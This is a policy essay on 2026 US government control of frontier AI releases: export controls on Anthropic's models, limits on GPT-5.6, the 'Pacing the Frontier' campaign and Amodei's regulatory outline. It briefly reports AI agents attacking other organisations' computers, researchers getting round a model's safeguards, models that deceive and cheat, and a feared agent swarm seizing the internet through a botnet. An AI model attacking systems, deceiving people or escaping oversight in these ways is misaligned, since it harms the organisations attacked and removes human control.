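In April Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and the administration began to worry about what such models could do. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, and the public would get the model after that.

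Trump also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience measures of this kind.

Under a disclaimer in the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them. Officials couldn't cite that section as their authority for licensing, but they could still look for authority elsewhere. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway without an existing statute or a new one.

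Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing statute to restrict access to two versions of a model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Since it couldn't check its users' nationality, it switched off both versions for everyone.

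Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

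Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government published no evidence for its side. Still, officials heard three days after the release that somebody had got round the safeguards on a very capable hacking model, and they might reasonably have wanted a few days to find out what else was possible.

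### Two models return and a third waits

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and to let its foreign employees use the model again, but Fable remained unavailable.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, but only for about 20 partners, because the White House's cyber and science offices had asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI hadn't expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6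 Sol* said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and ordinary users. The company agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, which the administration approved on about 8 July.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, although Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. According to DW, Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for testing.

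Officials finished the voluntary framework by the executive order's 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government released 132 pages, which made the framework public only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

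The more important refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which reached the press in November. The government had found 30 further records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Protect Democracy had also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

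One of the exemptions the government claimed for the framework protects classified information, which could cover details of the NSA's tests. Another protects internal deliberations, which is an odd fit for a finished document that sets out how companies should submit their models.

### Is this licensing?

Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the steps together gave the president control over the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else gets it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view by 26 June, calling the order the start of an involuntary preapproval regime.

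Strictly, licensing means a developer needs permission before releasing a model. Lutnick's letter fits that definition for foreign users, except that it came after the release. The request to OpenAI doesn't fit, because the company could legally have refused. Whether the voluntary framework amounts to licensing depends on what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). This gives developers good reason to treat the framework as compulsory. Calling it compulsory would be wrong if a company released a covered model without offering it for review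 and the bureau did nothing.

Some of this control may be good policy, because early access can give defenders a head start, and GPT-5.6's limited release lasted less than two weeks. But early access helps only if the right defenders get it, and nobody outside the government and the companies can check who got it.

### The reasons officials gave

None of the reasons that officials gave for these steps involves AI escaping human control or causing human extinction.

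| Step | Stated reasons |
|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Cyberattacks, theft of American technology, keeping the US lead in AI |
| Export order, 12 June | Use by foreign military intelligence, and control of an emerging technology essential to national security |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, late June | Security concerns while officials built a system for testing models |
| Return of Fable 5, 30 June | Anthropic's promises on security risks, future models and malicious activity |

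The NSA's threshold measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen or tended to deceive its developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift away from AI safety, such as building human values into models, towards security against outside threats. A memorandum that Trump issued on 5 June comes closest to addressing control. It calls for the AI used by national security agencies to be "steerable, and controllable", but doesn't restrict what companies may release.

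Trump's later statements point the same way, though not consistently. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg).

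The hoax remark came three months after the export order, so it is weak evidence of what Trump thought in June, and some of his officials may have been more worried than he was. But the order he signed in June criticises "overly burdensome regulation" and justifies early access solely on national security grounds. Unless those reasons concealed a fear of extinction, which the president publicly mocks, the administration took control of releases without the existential-risk frame, so the frame is not necessary for this kind of centralisation.

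Hostility to Anthropic is a more plausible hidden motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the administration soon restricted OpenAI too, and it let Anthropic's models return within three weeks, which would be surprising if it only wanted to hurt the company. Whether hostility was the motive hardly matters for the question of what causes centralisation, because it would not involve a fear of extinction either.

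The conclusion may not extend to proposals that would stop everyone, including the government that enforces them. Those may well need the existential-risk frame. An official could take a product offline around the world in one evening, which is a great deal of power, but the order didn't touch training, research or other countries' models. Fear for national security would be a poor basis for a worldwide ban like the one MIRI proposes, since a government that fears China's hackers will usually want better AI than China has.

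These events also partly support critics who use the concept of securitisation. Officials invoked a grave threat to justify measures outside normal politics, and the export order meets all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for extraordinary intervention. But the threat was to American networks, and governments used such arguments long before anyone worried about AGI.

The administration opposed regulating AI but controlled it closely. These positions are more compatible than they may seem, because a published rule binds the officials who apply it as well as the companies. When a Republican congressman asked at the July hearing about the bureau's approach to making rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Without rules, his bureau could treat each model as it saw fit. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy".

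### Did earlier warnings prepare the ground?

A defender of the original theory could argue that years of warnings about catastrophe made this possible, even if nobody in the administration believed them. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving the government models to test before release since 2024, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, noted in May. The Congressional Research Service finds that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in President Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, which Trump had rescinded when he returned to office. Officials who wanted to inspect new models in 2026 already had testers in the Commerce Department and companies used to cooperating with them.

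Two days before the government blocked its model, Anthropic itself had called for the government to have something like this power. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 10 June for mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

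However, officials adopted only part of what people worried about catastrophe had proposed. They kept early access and the tests for hacking, but left out loss of control and biological weapons, as well as the independent assessment and the protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" that Amodei had asked for. The export order also used a tool from another field, which the Commerce Department would have had even if nobody had written about AGI. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had regularly sent private letters of this kind to stop sales of computer chips to China.

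The government's motive didn't depend on the warnings either. Mythos could find and exploit flaws in real software, and a security agency can worry about that without a theory of superintelligence, just as it restricted encryption without one. The warnings probably made the government quicker to act in 2026 and gave it people who knew how to test a model, but they don't explain why it acted in secret or chose export controls.

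Better evidence may exist in records the government is withholding. One is a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, apparently with a discussion of legal authority. Drafts and memos like this could show whether anyone raised loss of control as an argument and was overruled, or whether the subject never came up.

Even if the warnings helped, the case is hard to reconcile with the claim that people who fear extinction are the ones who favour unaccountable power. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic asked for a blocking power within a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had asked for these protections before the letter arrived, so the request was not simply a reaction to losing a product.

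### Legal basis, criteria and appeal

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence for exports that pose an unacceptable risk of serving military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

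Neither ground fits the order well. The second covers military-intelligence users in a specified group of countries, yet the order required a licence for every foreign national, including civilians from countries such as Canada. It is also doubtful that giving foreigners access to Fable counts as an export. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, but somebody who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's parameters or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau itself took the view that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover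 it.

The department's best response may be to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If foreigners can copy a model's abilities by questioning it, access begins to look like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on showing technology to foreigners exempt the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and thought some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which showed that the letter restricted the models themselves, regardless of what they were answering.

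No court ruled on the controls while they were in force. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. When an official can impose a restriction overnight and withdraw it within three weeks, the restriction will often end before a judge hears the case. Developers also have reason not to sue, because they will need the same officials' goodwill for their next model. The executive order does not help them, since it states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government.

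Congress had trouble getting answers in time. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, what Anthropic had to do to get its models back and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice procedures in the 2018 act. Kessler said at the July hearing that the kind of letter used to restrict Fable required no review by other agencies. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, so restricting Fable worldwide involved fewer checks than approving the sale of a single machine might.

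The Atlantic Council suggests that the government publish its criteria and, before suspending a widely used model, produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. The time limit would not have helped Anthropic, whose models were back after 19 days. The written finding would have helped much more, because officials would have had to say what Fable could do that other models couldn't, and Anthropic could have answered in the first week with its tests of Haiku and the other models.

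The proposal also addresses a weakness in the voluntary framework. If the government blocks a model because its developer disclosed a dangerous ability, other developers will be tempted to disclose less. The Atlantic Council would therefore avoid review thresholds that depend on what companies volunteer. It would have CAISI, the department's testing centre, carry out the evaluations, and would let the export bureau restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding against it.

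Conner would let the government keep the power to block models. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He worries that a president could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which his family had invested. He has no evidence that either has happened, but voters can't find out while the list of partners remains secret. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, require disclosure, and let developers make the government defend its reasons in court.

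## The 2026 calls to pace the frontier and the charge of regulatory capture

Like Conner, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for blocking powers with proper procedures in a plan published on 30 November 2026. His plan would let the government stop a company from training a dangerous model as well as from releasing one. Trump's officials justified their controls by pointing to hackers and foreign armies, but Amodei also fears that people could lose control of AI, so his plan tests the existential-risk frame more directly. He also runs one of the companies the plan would regulate, and critics suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the firms it regulates.

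### From the July letter to the November outline

The campaign takes its name from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

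The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would carry on. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague. Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the statement left open who would hold the power it called for.

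In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at about 10 per cent.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

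Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman joined the call for a slowdown the same day, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed.

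Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His case for delay therefore depends on researchers being able to learn from smaller failures, which the five-step argument for central control assumes they can't do.

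His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned the general idea into an outline for legislation. It also rejected a general pause, which Amodei called "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

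He accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, though he thinks the right choices could make them very small. This separates him from people who demand complete prevention. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, for example, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Both fear a catastrophe, but Lifland would accept much less of the remaining risk, so he would need a far more powerful authority to remove it.

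### Who would gain power

Amodei's outline would give new authority to several different bodies.

| Measure | What it requires | Who gains authority | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses each new frontier model when it starts to train it or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents | The company keeps the first judgement, but regulators gain information | Evaluators and regulators who see the sensitive details |
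| Outside testing | Every frontier model goes through mandatory tests | Government agencies, or testers they license | The licensing agency can check private testers, and courts can check the agency |
| Evaluators inside companies | Outsiders get roughly the same access as employees | The evaluators' organisations | Other evaluators, and the public if the reports come out |
| Power to block | The government can stop training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable | A government agency | An administrative procedure fixed in advance |
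| Waiting period | A much stronger model can't help to build later ones for its first 60 to 90 days | An agency that can lengthen the wait | Legislators, if they set a maximum |

The assessments would begin before release, so they would cover the stage when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. But a company may be too optimistic about its own model, so the assessments need readers who can challenge them.

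The power to block is the largest transfer of authority. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Those words fairly describe what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. Lifland supports the power but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. A good procedure could make officials give reasons and hear a company's objections, but it couldn't provide a reliable test of whether a model was safe.

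Amodei also proposes that a qualified agency block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, says that this and the general blocking power add up to "something close to a license to train". In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies could use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

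Thresholds give officials more discretion than a limit on computing would. An inspector can count the operations a company uses, but must judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its abilities. A company that expects to persuade the agency might therefore prefer thresholds to a crude limit, while a newcomer that officials don't know might prefer the limit.

The waiting period addresses what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. AI can't yet do this, but he thinks it may be able to soon. During the wait, the company's researchers could keep using older models, which would often be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) therefore estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the policy would delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of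 the year or two Amodei hopes for. Their estimate depends on the assumptions of the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which they used.

The agency could extend the wait "substantially" to gain more time. If officials extended it from 90 days to three years, they would come close to banning AI-assisted research on new frontier models without a vote by legislators. A maximum length in the statute would prevent that, but it would also make the agency slower to respond if the danger grew.

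Two other parts of the outline limit centralisation. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable in court for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points. Like the bills in Congress, these provisions would guard against a federal agency that was too lenient but not one that was too strict.

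For now, the companies are setting their own limits. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, 2026). It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says the delay let it move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues. But Lifland's median estimate is that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. The mathematician Olle Häggström was also disappointed by the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

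Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, they did not specify a role for government, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. The heads of the two rival companies had issued similar warnings but drawn different conclusions about how much power the state should have.

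### Is the fear a cover for excluding rivals?

Amodei's latest proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, had been critical since September. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). In December, Axios reported that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, 2026).

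The charge of regulatory capture can be about motive or effect. The first accusation is that AI companies exaggerate the danger so that the government will shut out their competitors. The second is that the rules would favour large companies, whatever their proposers intended. Trent makes the first when he writes that existential risk is Anthropic's marketing department. Sacks made the second on 30 November, when he warned that a proposed computing threshold would burden smaller developers.

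Scott Alexander answers the accusation about motive in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) by pointing out that experts with no stake in the companies are worried too. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

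People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, so the percentages could be too high for researchers in general. But hundreds of academics have no obvious reason to help Anthropic exclude its rivals. Alexander also names people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, risked about $2 million in equity when he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause on leaving OpenAI, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

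The warnings are also older than the companies, so Amodei could hardly have invented the danger to protect Anthropic. He was discussing the danger of superintelligence with other people interested in AI safety in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about how to get competing organisations to cooperate on safety.

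This evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that the fear of AI is entirely a corporate invention. It does not rule out a subtler influence, because a person can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the remedy that suits their company. OpenAI's June proposals for federal regulation may be an example. The Institute for Security and Technology finds in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the proposals describe the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessors the system would depend on. The override would free OpenAI from obligations to the states, while good measurement might reveal problems with its models.

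Amodei's outline fits that suspicion less well, since it keeps state laws and lawsuits that could cost Anthropic a lot of money. Yet the political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that anyone in Amodei's position can separate moral concern from self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November.

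None of Alexander's evidence shows what the rules would do. The researchers in the survey wanted more safety research, and a government could pay for that without licensing anybody. Many of those researchers might oppose Amodei's plan.

### What the rules would do to competition

Fixed costs are the simplest way well-meant rules can help large companies. Suppose that assessments, tests and evaluators cost every frontier developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million, which might make the smaller company give up. An exemption for smaller companies would help, and California already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

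The threshold Sacks warned about was 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what leading models now take to train (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). It would have covered Meta's Llama 3.1 but not DeepSeek-V3. Sacks has a point, because a company far behind the frontier could still have to comply. Legislators could address this by using California's threshold, which is ten times higher, and raising it as training runs grow.

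Other parts of the outline might reduce the advantage of the largest companies. The waiting period applies to a frontier model that is much more capable than earlier ones, so it would delay the leading company most. A competitor three months behind could catch up during the leader's 90-day wait, unless its own new model also had to wait.

The threshold for safeguards would probably disadvantage developers of open-weight models, because users can remove the protections, making it harder to convince an agency that they match a model's abilities. Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The company may mean it, but the rule could still leave the most capable models with developers who keep their parameters private.

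A deal among the companies would be a greater threat to competition. In his September plan, Amodei asks companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and he admits that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Such agreements raise antitrust concerns because competitors who agree to limit how quickly they improve their products can harm their customers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Even if the request is sincere, executives who meet to discuss the speed of research could also find ways to divide the market. A waiting period set by legislators would slow every company without negotiations between rivals, so any exemption should be narrow, if one is needed at all.

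Matthew Petti's criticism is also mainly about effects. In Reason's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), he describes many AI researchers as moved by "an almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon replace humanity, so proof that their fear is sincere does not answer his criticism. He argues that they would keep AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly", and that a ban on uncontrolled research would stop the public from understanding AI and building defences against its misuse.

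Petti takes the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* as a statement of what the movement wants, but *AI 2027* does not recommend that ending. Petti's objection to secrecy is strong against a closed international laboratory such as MAGIC, but weaker against Amodei's outline, which would oblige companies to disclose serious incidents and let outsiders examine their work. The outline would not create a monopoly by law, but consolidation remains a risk because a few companies could end up sharing a market that nobody else can afford to enter.

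In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), published on the website UnHerd, Michael Lind objects that self-regulation and a comprehensive new law both treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence. He argues that existing laws, modified where necessary, can deal with the threats. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden, both took roughly this position in the same week. Khan had written that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Lind's position is close to Mueller's argument for regulating AI sector by sector, and it has the same gap where a model does harm during training.

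The headline's comparison with Covid comes with the warning that "rushed regulation is bad regulation". In 2020 governments restricted daily life before they knew exactly how the virus spread, and people still disagree about which restrictions did more good than harm. That is a good reason to put time limits on emergency powers over AI. But the virus was a real threat that killed millions, and the AI Futures Project draws the opposite lesson from the pandemic. The comparison also fits an overnight order like the one against Fable better than a bill that Congress would debate for months.

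### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that companies have begun to carry out, so they offer some evidence of how shared oversight works. He takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic set out its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

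| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff, with access like an employee's; other evaluators get less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

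In early November, METR published its finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). The Straits Times attributes the acceleration to help from AI. The finding embarrassed Amodei, and its publication is evidence that METR is free to contradict the company in public.

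It was not a very hard test, however. Investors who were about to buy or had just bought Anthropic's shares may have been pleased to hear that its research was speeding up. A report that a new model had a serious safety fault, finished a week before the model's release, would be a much harder test of the agreement. Outsiders also can't judge whether redactions are narrow without seeing what was removed. Evaluators could reduce this problem by stating how many passages the company removed and whether the omissions changed their conclusions.

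OpenAI's ability to ask for a delay could matter as much as the redactions. If an evaluator agreed to wait 30 days before reporting a fault, and OpenAI released the model in the second week, customers would learn of the danger too late to avoid it. Four organisations are less likely than one to overlook a problem, but if each agreement covers a different part of the company, they may all miss a problem that involves several parts.

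Karpf objects that the comparison with banking leaves out the government's power to impose serious penalties, which is why banks listen to their supervisors. METR's staff can tell the public that a company has broken a promise, but they can't fine it or stop a training run. Anthropic also made its commitment voluntarily, so without a law it could withdraw the access later.

Amodei's proposed legislation would supply much of this missing force by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators and giving the government the power to block a model. Evaluators would provide the information and the government would enforce the rules, which would make it harder for one official to invent a danger or for one company to hide one. But companies would have more reason to influence the evaluators, whose reports could lead the government to block a model. Rules on who pays the evaluators, who can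 dismiss them and whether they may later work for the company would matter more than they do today.

Under the present arrangements, an evaluator who learned of the Medicare breach when OpenAI did could have urged the company to tell the Australian government immediately. If OpenAI had refused, the evaluator could have prepared a public report, though OpenAI could have asked for a delay. The evaluator would have had no legal power to make OpenAI tell the government.

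## What studies find about the effects of the existential-risk frame

Most arguments about how fear of extinction affects policy rely on cases, such as Amodei's plan or California's two bills. A case can't show what legislators or officials would have done without that fear. Researchers have looked for better evidence by comparing documents and testing messages on the public.

### What people who use the frame propose

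Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) gives critics of the frame some direct support. It compares a text from people who fear extinction with one from accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and one from critical scholars, who focus on present harms such as surveillance and bias. The comparison covers each text's vision of the future, social values, view of science and view of how far people can still change the outcome. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that the remedy in the first text "implicitly privileges technocratic governance and centralised global coordination".

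Oldenburg and Papyshev base their comparison on three documents, one for each camp. The one about extinction is by MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty against superintelligence. MIRI wants complete prevention, so it poorly represents others who fear extinction. If the researchers had chosen Amodei's November essay instead, they would have found a power to block models alongside state laws, lawsuits and a fixed procedure. Their result shows that one prominent organisation combines the existential-risk frame with central control.

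They also found that all three texts treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. Marc Andreessen, who represents the accelerationists, accepts only markets and technology, and the critical scholars' text relies on pressure from marginalised communities. Outlooks other than fear of extinction therefore also narrow the choice of policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Chinese AI policy as centrally planned, but for economic development and social stability. They do not settle how ideas about AI reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

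### How governments turn AI into a security matter

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press for signs of securitisation. It found that the government bodies used two kinds of language. They used threat-based language to name an enemy and demand urgent action, and risk-based language to describe dangers that nobody can eliminate entirely and to recommend precaution and regulation.

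A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentions China 696 times. Of the themes the researchers marked in the report, they classed 10.7 per cent as militarisation and 3.3 per cent as regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, they classed 1.6 per cent as militarisation and 20.3 per cent as regulation.

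Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that rivalry between states and the outlook of military institutions encourage threat-based language, while existing regulators and their tools encourage risk-based language. They consider their evidence inconclusive on whether presidents' politics also matter.

Scientists and technical organisations more often wrote about a danger to all humanity, but even then they didn't always ask for exceptional powers. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks" and proposed research and prudent international governance in response.

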